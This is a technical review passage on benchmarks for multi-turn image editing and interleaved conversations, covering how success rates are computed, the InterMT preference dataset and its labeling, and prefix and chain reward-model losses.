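Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.1 Kontext don't natively accept a conversation history, so Ye and colleagues combined the original photo and all the messages so far into one input. Qwen-Image-Edit's collapse at turn three may be partly due to this workaround.

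Content consistency falls for every model, as expected from contamination. But it is a poor metric by itself, because a model that returns the photo unchanged gets a perfect score. Ye and colleagues average the three metrics, so such a model would still score 33. This helps explain why BAGEL's average at turn three (57.9) nearly equals GPT-Image-1's (58.5) although its instruction-following rate is 12 points lower. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean of instruction following and consistency, so such a model scores zero.

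These numbers support dilution less strongly than the attention plots do. If BAGEL increasingly forgot the rule, its global awareness score should fall further below its instruction-following score each turn. But the gap is 6.7 points at turn one, where there is nothing to remember, then 2.6 and 6.6 at the next two turns. GPT-Image-1's gap widens from 5.0 to 9.3, but drops to 0.5 in between. The comparison is rough because the two metrics use different judges and a misread pronoun lowers both scores.

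Better evidence comes from a prompt change in which Ye and colleagues had the untrained BAGEL restate the current request before each edit, replacing pronouns and writing out any standing rule. Global awareness rose from 39.6% to 46.1% at turn two and from 43.6% to 46.8% at turn three, but by only 1.6 points at turn one. Restating the request helped more when there were earlier turns to draw on, but more than half of the edits were still wrong.

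### How many sessions go right from start to finish

A user who needs three edits cares whether all three work. "Success at turn two" can mean several different rates, and they can differ widely. Suppose that in 100 sessions, the first edit succeeds in 60, the second succeeds in 45, and both succeed in 36. The per-turn rate at turn two is 45%. The conditional rate, which counts only sessions where the first edit succeeded, is 36 out of 60, or 60%. The cumulative rate, which is the share of all sessions where both edits succeeded, is 36%.

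Conditional rates multiply. With S_t for success at turn t,

$$P(S_1, S_2, S_3) = P(S_1)\; P(S_2 \mid S_1)\; P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)$$

In the main text, Ye and colleagues describe the instruction-following rate as the share of previously successful prompts that succeed again at the current turn. On that reading, BAGEL succeeds at all three turns in about 11% of sessions (0.514 × 0.421 × 0.502), GPT-Image-1 in about 25% (0.663 × 0.604 × 0.621), and Nano Banana 2 in about 18%.

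In the appendix, however, instruction following depends only on the pictures before and after the current edit, with no requirement that earlier turns succeeded. Ye and colleagues call their rate the "marginal task success rate", a term from EdiVal-Agent, where Chen, Zhang and colleagues use it for a plain per-turn rate. If the figures are per-turn rates, they don't determine the share of sessions that succeed at every turn, which could be anywhere from 0% to 42% for BAGEL and from 0% to 60% for GPT-Image-1. The products, 11% and 25%, would be correct only if success at one turn were independent of success at the others. Some photos are easier to edit than others, so success at one turn probably makes success at the others more likely, and the true figures would be higher.

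Global awareness is easier to interpret. Its judge goes through a session in order and stops at the first failure, so a later turn gets a verdict only if the earlier ones passed. The scores are consistent with pass rates conditional on passing the earlier turns. They can't be cumulative, because a cumulative rate never rises and BAGEL's goes from 39.6% to 43.6%. On that reading, multiplying the rates across turns gives the share of sessions in which every edit obeyed both the latest message and the earlier context, which is about 8% for BAGEL, 15% for Nano Banana 2 and 19% for GPT-Image-1.

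Conditional rates are computed on fewer sessions at each turn. If 51.4% of BAGEL's sessions pass turn one and 42.1% of those pass turn two, only about 156 of the 720 remain for turn three, and the standard error for a single run grows to four percentage points. The remaining sessions are also the easier ones, and they differ from model to model. BAGEL's apparent recovery at turn three may reflect this selection.

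EdiVal-Bench reports cumulative success, the share of sessions completed correctly through a given turn. Seedream 4.0 scored 75.9% through turn one, 55.6% through turn two and 41.6% through turn three. Through turn three, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 40.1%, Nano Banana 2 38.6% and Qwen-Image-Edit 22.6%. Ye and colleagues measured 16.4% for BAGEL.

Dividing each cumulative rate by the one before gives the conditional rate, which is the chance that a turn succeeds if all earlier turns did. Seedream 4.0's conditional rates are 76%, 73% and 75%, so it is about as reliable at turn three as at turn one, and its cumulative success falls only because each turn adds another chance to fail. Qwen-Image-Edit's are 73%, 60% and 51%, so it gets worse as it edits its own output. Training against contamination could help Qwen-Image-Edit a great deal, whereas Seedream 4.0 mainly needs to get better at single edits.

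### Scores of newer models

Chen, Wang and colleagues' MTEdit-Bench, from October 2026, covers newer models and longer sessions. It has 100 eight-turn sessions in which edits don't depend on earlier turns, and 150 four-turn sessions in which they do. Of those 150, 50 have a standing rule, 50 refer to earlier objects, and 50 follow the first edit with brief requests to adjust it, such as making flower stems longer again. A vision-language model scores each edit from 0 to 10. Once the score for instruction following or consistency drops below 6, the session has failed and all its later turns score zero.

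The table shows average instruction-following scores, with those zeros included.

| Model | No history needed, turn 4 | No history needed, turn 8 | Standing rule, turn 4 | Reference, turn 4 | Brief request, turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.53 | 8.83 | 8.02 | 7.84 | 6.42 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.31 | 7.99 | 7.64 | 8.70 | 6.38 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.62 | 7.11 | 7.82 | 8.42 | 7.72 |
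| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.34 | 6.38 | 8.68 | 7.30 | 6.72 |
| BAGEL | 4.57 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 1.68 | 0.70 |

At turn four, a different model leads in each kind of session. The narrow gaps mean little, since there are only 50 sessions of each kind that needs history and 100 of the kind that doesn't. However, Nano Banana Pro is clearly first when history isn't needed but well behind GPT Image 2 on brief requests, which suggests that the ability to use history is partly separate from the ability to edit. BAGEL, the base model for much of the training research, is far behind in every kind of session. The benchmark predates Nano Banana 3 and OpenAI's Images 2.6, so it doesn't include their scores.

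Success rates from different tests aren't comparable. On MTEdit-Bench, Nano Banana 2 averaged 7.99 out of a possible 10 at turn eight, so at least 80% of its sessions had passed the first seven edits. The same model completed 39% of three-turn sessions on EdiVal-Bench and an implied 18% on MICE-Bench. MTEdit-Bench uses different, hand-written instructions and a pass mark of 6 out of 10. EdiVal-Bench requires a detector to confirm exact counts and positions, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues found to be weaknesses of the first Nano Banana.

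### Tests that combine pictures with questions

Editing sessions cover only half of an interleaved conversation, because people also ask about the pictures. *WEAVE* (Chow, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced WEAVEBench, an early attempt to test both editing and questions, alongside a much larger training set. People with graduate degrees in science and engineering wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, which include 480 images and span science, creative work, logic and games. Some tasks require visual memory, for example restoring an object that an earlier edit removed. Others require knowledge of chemistry, physics or culture.

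A vision-language model scores each edited picture on its general quality, whether it meets a list of key points, and whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. To do this, it uses the original picture, the instruction, and a reference picture. Text answers get a score for accuracy.

Among 22 models, Nano Banana scored highest at 0.767 out of 1, just ahead of Seedream 4.0 at 0.765. FLUX.1 Kontext, the best dedicated editor, scored 0.689, and BAGEL scored 0.446. Most models did better on creative tasks than on science or logic tasks.

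Chow and colleagues also varied how much of the history the models received. The language model Qwen3-VL improved by 163% on questions when it received the history, so the questions depend on earlier turns. Qwen-Image-Edit's score fell by 5.3% with part of the history and 8.6% with more. Chow and colleagues conclude that commercial models can use the extra context and open models can't, but the evidence for commercial models is thin. When the full history replaced selected earlier images, Nano Banana's score rose only from 0.764 to 0.767, and Seedream 4.0's fell from 0.765 to 0.746.

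In another variant, the researchers put correct reference pictures into the history. Every model they tested improved, and Qwen-Image-Edit improved by 7.1%. This is direct evidence of contamination, since only the earlier pictures changed.

*IMUG-Bench* is much larger, with 12,034 turns across 3,113 sessions of two to six turns each. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote templates for 97 tasks, from changing clothes in a portrait to predicting a chemical reaction. Models filled in the templates, and two people checked the results. Some turns require a picture, and others are multiple-choice questions with one or more correct options.

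The most original part is a set of questions about the model's own pictures. The right answers depend on what the model drew, so a judge model determines the correct options from the finished picture. All eight models in the study scored substantially lower on these questions than on those with fixed answers. In one session, neither GPT-5 Image Mini nor BAGEL fully carried out a request to extend a portrait to the whole body. When asked about the shoes, both named a color that wasn't in the picture.

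For a multiple-choice question with N correct options, the score is

$$S = w\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{correct}} - n_{\mathrm{incorrect}}}{N}$$

where n_correct and n_incorrect count the right and wrong options that the model chose. The weight w is 1 for bare option letters, 0.75 for a slightly wrong format and 0.5 if the model adds an explanation. A perfect answer with a sentence of reasoning therefore earns half marks, so low text scores may partly reflect formatting. For pictures, the judge rates each item on a checklist from 0 to 5, and the score is the share of the available points.

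| Turn | GPT-5 Image Mini, text | GPT-5 Image Mini, images | Nano Banana, text | Nano Banana, images | BAGEL, text | BAGEL, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8 | 94.3 | 69.7 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 68.5 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 49.9 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 86.1 | 79.1 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 48.8 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 50.7 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 77.5 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 42.7 |
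| 6 | 77.2 | 54.8 | 72.8 | 58.7 | 44.8 | 24.7 |

Image scores fall at every turn, while text scores show no trend. Meng and colleagues attribute the fall to exposure bias, another name for the covariate shift described above. That is probably part of the cause, but the rows don't contain the same tasks. Only the longest sessions, such as wrapping a gift step by step, have a sixth turn. Later pictures also have to match earlier ones, while a first picture often has nothing to match. The drop from turn five to turn six in particular may be due more to the tasks than to the models.

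Meng and colleagues then tried to improve BAGEL's scores without training it. Its average image score rose from 54.1 to 65.9 when it summarized the request and wrote a plan before drawing. Drawing five pictures and keeping the one it rated highest gave 58.6. Checking and redrawing each picture once gave 55.2, and allowing three redraws gave 53.7, slightly worse than no check. The large gain from a written summary fits Ye and colleagues' result with restated requests.

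Neither WEAVEBench nor IMUG-Bench covers the choice between writing and drawing. *IntReal* (2026) points out that each WEAVEBench turn calls for a response in one modality. Each IMUG-Bench turn is also either a text turn or an image turn. *UniWeaver* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scores replies that mix text and pictures, but each reply answers a single request.

### A procedure for testing a model

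No single benchmark separates all these failures, but a sequence of tests can:

1. Test single edits on clean photos. Without this baseline, a weak editor looks like a forgetful one.
2. Run long sessions that need no memory, such as those in LME-Bench or MTEdit-Bench, and one in which every message asks for no change. A falling conditional success rate or visible drift points to contamination.
3. Run sessions with standing rules and references. MICE-Bench has the most, and MTEdit-Bench adds brief follow-up requests.
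4. Use IMUG-Bench to test questions about the model's own pictures.
5. Rerun the failed sessions with one change at a time. Repeat the early rule in the latest message, then, in a separate run, replace the previous picture with a correct one. If the repeated rule fixes the edit, dilution was probably to blame. If the correct picture fixes it, contamination was.

For each turn, a report should give the cumulative success rate, the conditional rate and the number of sessions used to calculate the conditional rate. It also has to state how it treats a session after a failure, because conventions differ. *AnchorEdit* (2026) ends the session at the first failed edit, MTEdit-Bench continues but records zeros, and LME-Bench continues but counts the session as unsuccessful from then on. Image quality has to be measured across all sessions, including failed ones. LME-Bench does this with a collapse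 rate, the share of sessions that have had two visibly degraded images in a row.

A comparison before and after training should use the same sessions, the same judge and several runs. With 100 sessions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five points, so detecting small gains requires more sessions. At least one benchmark should be unrelated to the training data. Training BAGEL on sessions from the MICE-Bench pipeline, with the benchmark's metrics as the reward, raised its instruction following at turn three by 8 points on MICE-Bench. Its cumulative success on EdiVal-Bench rose only from 16.4% to 18.5%.

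All of these tests use scripted users. The model's own pictures carry over from turn to turn, but its replies never affect what the user writes next. When an edit fails, the script continues as if it had worked. If the model never added the flower, the next message may still be "change its color to orange", which no model can carry out correctly. A real user would complain, rephrase the request, go back to an earlier version or give up. Scripted sessions therefore measure how long a model keeps performing well without help, but not how well it recovers when someone points out a mistake.

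Scripted tests also give a model no credit for asking a good question, since the script contains no answer to it. A model that learns to ask about the date before designing a concert poster would do better with a person but worse on a scripted test. Scripts also can't show how people respond to what they see. Someone may decide that an accidental change looks better than what they asked for, or drop the blue rule after seeing a blue cup next to the vase. A simulated user can supply answers and complaints, but the person who asked for the picture has to judge whether it is what they wanted.

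## Collecting conversations and human preferences

A preference dataset for interleaved conversations needs user messages that respond to earlier images, and human judgments of the model's replies. When work on InterMT began, few models could produce both text and images in one reply, so there were hardly any such conversations to collect. InterMT instead used language models and image tools to generate the conversations, then paid people to judge them.

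### Choosing the opening questions

*InterMT* began with about 100,000 examples that combine text and images. Public datasets, including RLHF-V, MM-RLHF and Align-Anything, supplied 72.1% of them. Another 22.8% came from websites such as WikiHow and Pinterest, and the researchers wrote the remaining 5.1%.

Many questions need only one answer. To find those that would keep a conversation going, the team defined five situations that lead to many turns:

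- The user can't yet say what they want and works it out along the way.
- The first answer is unsatisfactory, so the user tries again.
- The task is too complex for one step.
- The user is exploring a subject, or wants company, and has no fixed goal.
- The need is spread over text and images, as when a user attaches a photo of a jug and writes that the vase should look like this.

The first four come from research on how people search for information. GPT-4o then judged whether each example was likely to lead to further turns, for instance because it was vague or needed several steps, and helped rewrite the examples. This left 15,604 opening questions, about one for every six examples, covering more than 15 kinds of task, including hairstyle design, visual stories, charts and repeated image editing.

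Theory and a language model's estimate determined which conversations InterMT covers, so a developer whose users mostly retouch product photos can't assume that the dataset has the same mix of conversations.

### Growing a tree of conversations

Each opening question is the root of a tree of conversations. Models answer the question, other models play the user and respond to the answers, and the process repeats.

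Each model simulating the user is instructed to act as "a curious and thoughtful human". It can react emotionally, ask a deeper question, challenge something in the reply, move to the next step of a task, or end the conversation. Together, several models propose ten messages per turn. The pipeline removes malformed and repetitive ones and usually keeps one to three.

Each of these messages gets at least ten candidate replies from models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL. The models write only text and insert a placeholder with a short caption wherever a picture belongs. GPT-4o then chooses a tool based on the caption and the context. FLUX.1-schnell or Stable Diffusion can generate a new image, Gemini 2.0 Flash can edit an existing one, and a web search can find a real one on Google Images or Pinterest.

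In the vase conversation, the second reply would start as a sentence confirming the move and a placeholder for a picture of the vase at the left end of the table. An editing tool would then try to make that picture. The model writes the sentence before the tool makes the picture, so the sentence describes the planned edit and will be wrong if the tool leaves the vase in the middle.

The tools return several candidate images per placeholder, and the pipeline picks the one with the highest score

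$$S = 0.7\,Q + 0.3\,\frac{c+1}{2}$$

Here Q measures visual quality from 0 to 1. Sharpness and colorfulness each make up 25% of it, resolution 20%, and contrast 15%. The remaining 15% is a penalty for very dark or very bright images. The other term, c, is the similarity between the image and the text, computed with CLIP, a network that maps images and text into the same vector space.

Q matters more than the 70/30 split suggests. The pipeline rescales each component of Q so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0, but CLIP similarities usually fall in a narrow range. Suppose c is 0.30 for an image that matches the caption and 0.20 for one that doesn't. The matching image gains 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 points over the other, while the sharpest candidate gains 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 points over the blurriest, more than ten times as much. The formula will therefore often choose a sharp, colorful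 image that doesn't match the caption.

Later checks catch some of these mistakes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash look for contradictions and abrupt style changes between turns, and the pipeline typically keeps two to four replies to each message.

### Why the tree needs pruning

If the pipeline keeps M user messages and N replies to each, every round multiplies the number of paths through the tree by M × N. With two messages and three replies, there are 6 paths after one round, 36 after two, and 7,776 after five. With three messages and four replies, the top of the team's usual ranges, there would be 248,832 paths after five rounds.

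Labeling all of these paths would be impractical. At five minutes per path, one labeler would need 648 hours, or 81 eight-hour days, to label the 7,776 paths for a single opening question. Most of the work would also be repetitive, because many paths differ only in their last turn.

The team removed conversations with irrelevant images or follow-up questions that strayed too far, then selected from the rest for quality, coherence and diversity. Each opening question had produced at least eight conversations, about 125,000 in total, and the team kept 52,600. These contain 5.33 images on average, and 41.92% have five or more turns.

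All paths in a tree start with the same question, and many share several turns. This lets labelers compare both single replies and whole conversations, neither of which they could compare in a collection of unrelated chats.

However, pruning leaves the judge's training data with few examples of the irrelevant pictures and incoherent turns that a policy will produce during training. Anyone building a similar dataset should keep some of these failures and have people label them too.

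### How people labeled the conversations

Thirty full-time workers with experience in multimodal annotation did the labeling through an outside company. They earned an estimated $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, compared with a minimum wage of $3.66 in Beijing.

The labelers first scored individual turns on four dimensions and chose the better of two turns. Then they scored whole conversations on five more dimensions and chose the better conversation. The table summarises the guidelines in *InterMT*, with the percentage agreement between labelers in the last column.

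| Level | Dimension | What the labeler judges | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Local image-text consistency | Whether the text matches the images in this turn | Irrelevant text, or major errors about the image | All key details covered, no errors | 82.8 |
| Turn | Visual perceptual quality | Whether the image looks natural and free of distortion | Severe distortion or impossible structure | No visible flaws | 84.1 |
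| Turn | Contextual coherence | Whether the reply follows from the earlier turns | Irrelevant or contradictory | Fully consistent | 85.9 |
| Turn | Text quality | Whether the writing is clear, correct and free of repetition | Disorganised and hard to understand | Clear and well organised | 86.3 |
| Conversation | Context awareness | Whether the model remembers and uses what came before | History ignored | Nothing lost or contradicted | 82.1 |
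| Conversation | Helpfulness and completeness | Whether text and images together fulfil the request | Task can't be completed | Every requirement met | 81.4 |
| Conversation | Crucial step recognition | Whether the model completes the key steps in a sensible order | Key steps wrong or missing | All present and in order | 83.7 |
| Conversation | Global image-text consistency | Whether text and images match throughout, with images where needed | Images unrelated or missing | Perfect match | 80.6 |
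| Conversation | Style coherence | Whether images share a style and show the same subjects consistently | Clashing styles or subjects | Highly consistent | 83.2 |

Suppose the third picture of the vase has beautiful stripes, but the vase is back in the middle of the table and the text says it is still at the left end. Visual quality and text quality could both be 3. Image-text consistency would be lower because the text misstates the position, and contextual coherence would be lower because the reply undoes the change made in the second turn. A single overall score would not separate these faults.

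Some of the scoring rules could reinforce undesirable behavior in a model. Style coherence defaults to 3 when only one turn contains an image, so a model gets full marks for generating only one image. The score of −1 for omitting a required image limits this, but only when the labeler thinks an image was required. When a turn contains no generated image, the visual quality score applies to the image the user supplied, so it doesn't measure the model's image generation.

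The guidelines also classify highly subjective tasks, such as creative writing, as impossible to grade, and labelers could withdraw pairs they considered invalid. But creative writing is one of the dataset's task categories. If labelers often withdrew pairs because they were subjective, the dataset has few labels for the tasks on which people's tastes differ most.

For some dimensions, labelers wrote a reason for the score, a critique of the reply and suggestions for improving it. The team reports that this raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but its published figures show smaller gains of 4.6 points for crucial step recognition, 4.4 for local image-text consistency and 1.7 for visual quality. Written critiques are still useful because they can include details that a score of 1 leaves out, such as a vase being in the wrong place.

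A separate quality-control team reviewed the labels and sent back those with low consistency. The researchers also checked a sample of the data, 20% according to the *InterMT* preprint and 5–10% according to the published version. The result was 32,459 sets of preference annotations.

Agreement in InterMT averages 84.8% for the turn-level dimensions and 82.2% for the conversation-level ones, so people can judge whole conversations almost as consistently as single turns. Both figures are higher than the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues measured for single text answers. This doesn't mean conversations are easier to judge, because InterMT's labelers followed detailed criteria for each dimension and the review process removed some of the disagreements.

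### How the nine scores overlap

The strongest correlation the team highlights is 0.81, between visual quality and image-text consistency. Its square is 0.66, so one score accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other.

The team interprets the correlation as a sign that people need to see an image clearly before they can judge whether the text fits it. The way the replies are constructed suggests another explanation. The text comes first, so when a tool gets the image wrong, both scores fall. A halo effect is also possible, since the same labeler gives both scores and may mark down everything about an ugly reply. Having different people score the two dimensions would show how much of the correlation is due to the halo effect.

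Whatever the cause, the nine scores contain far fewer than nine independent pieces of information. A developer who adds them up with equal weights will count image quality nearly twice, and the trained model may learn to favor making attractive pictures over, say, remembering instructions.

Among the conversation-level dimensions, helpfulness was most closely associated with context awareness and consistency between images and text. The team also found that replies could score well turn by turn while the conversation drifted in style or skipped key steps. Like the concert poster example, this finding supports collecting conversation-level labels in addition to turn-level ones.

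### What users of InterMT should watch for

The introduction to *InterMT* argues that users' preferences change as they see results, and that capturing this requires human feedback throughout the interaction. But in the dataset, people gave feedback only after models had written both sides of the conversation. The labelers hadn't asked for the images, and they couldn't redirect the conversation if their preferences changed.

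Simulated users also write differently from real ones. *Real or Robotic?* generated 100,000 simulated text dialogues and paired them with real conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with language models. The match was fairly poor, with systematic differences in style and other properties. InterMT's instructions probably widen the gap for image work, because they ask for thoughtful follow-up questions, while someone fixing a picture may just type "bigger".

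Developers can still use the labels to train a judge to compare two replies to a given history. InterMT's messages are weaker evidence of what a real user would say next, so developers should compare them with real chats before training a user simulator on them.

Another problem is that the replies come from a mix of language models, image generators and web searches, while the policy to be trained may be a single model such as BAGEL. A judge trained on these replies may learn to prefer authentic photos to images with small rendering errors. But every image the policy generates will have its own kind of errors, so the judge will have to rank images unlike those it was trained on.

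Using the pairs directly for DPO would also bring back the covariate shift that REFUEL was designed to remove. It is safer to train an initial judge on InterMT, as its paper did, and then have people label a sample of the policy's own conversations to check whether the judge still ranks them correctly.

The preprint's main text gives the license as CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with attribution, but an appendix gives it as CC BY-NC 4.0, which doesn't allow commercial use. The published version gives only CC BY-NC 4.0, and the team lists the same license for its source datasets. Academic researchers can use the data under either license, but a company should assume that commercial use is prohibited. Neither license settles the rights to images found on Google Images and Pinterest, because the team can't license images it doesn't own.

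### WEAVE-100k and IntReal

WEAVE-100k, the training set that accompanies WEAVEBench, is larger than InterMT but has no preference labels. Its 100,000 samples average 3.8 turns each and contain more than 370,000 turns and 500,000 images in total.

Chow and colleagues built the samples so that later turns depend on earlier images. In some, the model combines images from previous turns into a new one. In others, it removes or replaces an object and later brings it back, so it must remember what the object looked like. Other samples have the model imagine alternatives before combining them, or follow a story or a fixed sequence of edits. Each sample includes correct output images.

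Fine-tuning BAGEL on WEAVE-100k raised its WEAVEBench score from about 0.45 to 0.64. On GEdit-Bench, an outside test of single edits, its score rose only from 6.52 to 6.83. The dataset therefore seems good for teaching the basic skill before preference training starts. However, a correct image doesn't show which of two imperfect images people would prefer.

A developer could create pairs without any labeling by treating the reference image as preferred and the policy's own attempt as rejected. But if the reference images share a distinctive look, that look is the easiest way to tell the two apart, and training will reward the policy for imitating it even when the policy's image followed the instruction equally well.

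*IntReal* contains 100,000 samples with 538,452 images from seven real-world sources, including Wikipedia, the travel guide WikiVoyage, the Chinese recipe site Xiachufang and the cartoon *Curious George*. The team first filtered out poor-quality images, near-duplicates, and images with watermarks or human faces. The language model Qwen3.5 then polished the text and wrote a prompt for each document to answer. Only about 10% of the collected samples remained, because the team discarded any document with even one bad segment.

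The dataset therefore pairs largely real answers with artificial questions. Each sample contains one request and one long illustrated answer, with no user feedback partway through. It can teach a model where to place pictures in a recipe, but not how to respond when the user says the dough looks wrong. Because it contains no faces, it is also a poor source of examples for generating portraits or keeping a person recognisable between edits.

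Fine-tuning the unified model SenseNova-U1 on IntReal raised its score for rich text from 21.8 to 28.2 out of 100, but lowered its image aesthetics score from 79.6 to 75.1 and its score for how well new images fit the preceding context from 87.3 to 83.0. Further training with rewards for the images recovered most of these losses. IntReal is therefore another starting point for a policy, but the preferences have to come from elsewhere.

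### Recording people as they steer

Google's PASTA, a 2024 project on text-to-image generation, comes closer to recording how people steer a model. Its agent expands a user's prompt in several ways and shows the resulting images. The user picks what they like, and the agent uses the choice to prepare the next round. The researchers recorded human raters doing this over several rounds, so the same person judged the images and directed the session.

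They then combined these records with larger single-round preference datasets to build simulated users. One model estimates how much a user likes an image, and another predicts which option the user will choose. The researchers assumed that users fall into types with different tastes, and fitted the models by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each user's type and updating each type's tastes.

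Modeling types of users helps because a user's earlier choices can reveal their preferences. Suppose half of all users choose the photorealistic option 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Averaged over all users, the two styles are equally popular, so a single Bradley–Terry reward gives them the same score. But if a user picks the photorealistic option twice in a row, the probability that they belong to the first type is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. InterMT's labels can't be used this way because the labelers' tastes didn't influence the messages in the history.

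PASTA's simulated users have a firmer basis than a language model told to be curious, because their choices were fitted to human ones. But PASTA's agent returns only images, so a model can't learn from its data when to answer in words, when to generate an image, or when to ask a question.

### Planning a new collection

None of these datasets combines live users, interleaved replies from the policy itself, and labels for both individual turns and whole conversations. A developer who wants all three has to collect new data, and the choices about how to collect it affect one another.

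Live users know what they want and can change their minds, but they are poorly suited to comparing two continuations of a conversation because seeing the first affects how they respond in the second. A simulated user can continue both branches from the same point, so it makes sense to generate most branched conversations with simulated users that have a definite goal, and to use a smaller set of live sessions to check whether they behave realistically. Live users may upload personal photos, so those sessions need explicit consent for training.

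The policy's own replies are the best ones to label once the policy is reasonably good. Early on, they may be as poor as BAGEL's in MTEdit-Bench, and a choice between two failed images provides little training signal. A collection could begin with replies from stronger systems and replace them with the policy's own as it improves. Labeling in several rounds with a training run between them, as in IterPO, is better than spending the whole budget before training begins.

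Labelers need to see enough of the conversation to recognise the value of a clarifying question, as the blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out. InterMT's rating dimensions don't directly reward a good clarifying question. Labelers would judge the question more fairly if they saw how both branches of the conversation ended before choosing.

Labelers could also mark each visible fault as new or inherited from an earlier picture, which would help with state contamination. Without this label, InterMT's visual quality score could penalize a reply for a fault it inherited. With it, training could penalize the reply that introduced the fault, and the share of inherited faults would measure the contamination.

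The table gives rough wage costs for collecting labels at $9.40 an hour, the middle of InterMT's pay range. The estimates are based on five-turn conversations that split at the first reply, with 20 seconds to read each turn and 10 seconds per score or choice. For live users, they include 90 seconds per turn to write a message, wait, and choose between two replies, plus 30 seconds for a final rating.

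| Design | What one session yields | Minutes | Wage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices only | The better first reply and the better conversation | 3.7 | $0.57 |
| All nine scores plus the two choices | 50 scores and 2 choices | 12 | $1.88 |
| The same with five minutes of written critique | 50 scores, 2 choices and explanations | 17 | $2.66 |
| Live user | 5 turn-level choices and 1 final rating | 8 | $1.25 |

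These figures exclude management, computing and quality checks, and a second labeler would double the first three. The first two designs contain the same two choices, because only the first replies share a history and later replies respond to different messages. A developer could have three different pairs compared for the price of one fully scored pair. Full scores and critiques are worth the extra cost on a sample large enough to show why people prefer one conversation to another, with the rest of the budget going to plain choices.

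The live sessions yield many choices for their cost, all made by the person who wrote the request. But each session follows only the chosen replies, so the developer can't tell whether a rejected reply would have led to a better conversation. The developer could ask the same person to start again with the same request and then compare the two conversations, but that person would already have seen the first set of pictures. The developer would have to vary which version of the model comes first so that having seen those pictures doesn't consistently favor one version.

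## Training a reward model on turns or whole conversations

InterMT's labelers compared single turns and also compared whole conversations, and a reward model can learn from either kind of comparison. The choice of which to train on affects the reward model's input, which of its scores are comparable, and which behaviors the policy learns from those scores.

### The prefix loss and the chain loss

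*InterMT* compares two versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. The prefix loss uses two replies to the same history. In the notation introduced with the Markov decision process, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prefix}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(s_t, y_t^{w}) - r(s_t, y_t^{l})\big)\Big]$$

The history s_t = (u₁, y₁, …, u_t) includes everything up to and including the user's message at turn t. The labeler preferred reply y_t^w to reply y_t^l. The reward model's score for a reply given the history is r. As before, σ is the logistic function, and 𝔼 is the average over all labeled pairs.

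In the vase conversation, a prefix pair could come from turn three, with a history that runs from the opening request to the photo of the jug. In the preferred reply, the vase has the jug's stripes and still stands at the left end of the table. In the other reply, the stripes are just as good but the vase is back in the middle. Because both replies follow the same history, the pair trains the reward model to score the reply that keeps the vase on the left higher.

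The chain loss uses two whole conversations that start with the same question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{chain}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(u_1, c^{w}) - r(u_1, c^{l})\big)\Big]$$

u₁ is the opening question, and c = (y₁, u₂, y₂, …, u_T, y_T) is everything that follows it over T turns. The labeler preferred c^w to c^l. In InterMT's formula, the opening question's index is 0 in some places and 1 in others. The formula also requires the two conversations to have different first replies.

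In one chain pair, conversation A is the one that ends with the striped vase at the left end of the table. Conversation B starts with the vase on a cluttered table. When the user asks for a clear table, the model removes the clutter but shrinks the vase. When the user then attaches the photo of the jug, the model replaces the vase with the jug, including its handle. A labeler prefers A. The loss contains only one score per conversation, so it doesn't indicate which of B's three replies lowered its quality the most.

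The user's messages also differ between A and B. A conversation can lose because its user asked for something harder, and the chain loss then lowers its score for a reason the model couldn't control. Prefix pairs avoid this problem.

A judge trained on prefix pairs, like any reward model trained on single replies, has no common baseline for scores from different turns. The chain loss gives whole conversations a common baseline if they start from the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so it can use scores for single replies if all replies in the group follow the same history, and scores for whole conversations if all conversations in the group start from the same question.

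### What InterMT's experiments found

The InterMT team trained judges from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. They split the data at random, with 90% for training and 10% for testing, but kept all conversations from the same opening question in the same set. Branches of one tree share turns, so without this grouping, the first two turns of a test conversation could also appear in the training data.

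In InterMT, turn-level preferences were easier to model than preferences over whole conversations. Judges trained directly on whole conversations often missed finer preferences, especially when the conversations were long and complex. Inconsistent labels probably explain little of this, since labelers agreed almost as often about conversations as about turns. With a whole conversation, the judge has more to read and weigh but only one choice to learn from. The amount of training data may also have differed, since InterMT describes matching data and computation only for a later experiment.

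The team then tested each kind of judge on the other kind of preference. Transfer worked in both directions, which *InterMT* attributes to later turns usually depending on the intent behind the opening question. It worked better from conversations to turns than the reverse. According to the team, this is because preferences about a whole conversation reflect stable, overall tendencies, while preferences about a turn are short-lived and depend on context.

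The losses suggest a simpler explanation. A judge trained on whole conversations has to score every reply in them, and a first turn is a very short conversation. In a prefix pair, both replies follow the same earlier turns, so training on these pairs doesn't teach the judge to grade those turns or to weigh a good second turn against a bad fourth one.

A judge could also transfer successfully without being able to follow a conversation. Labelers tend to prefer attractive pictures whether they are comparing turns or whole conversations, so a judge that had learned only to recognise such pictures would transfer fairly well in both directions. A stricter test would use only pairs in which labelers gave both options the same score for visual quality.

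In another experiment, the team trained judges on the first k turns and tested how well they predicted preferences at later turns. The team used the same amount of data and computation for each value of k and repeated the experiment with datasets of different sizes. Judges trained on more turns were more accurate on later turns, but the benefit shrank the further ahead the test turn was. InterMT calls this a multi-turn scaling law.

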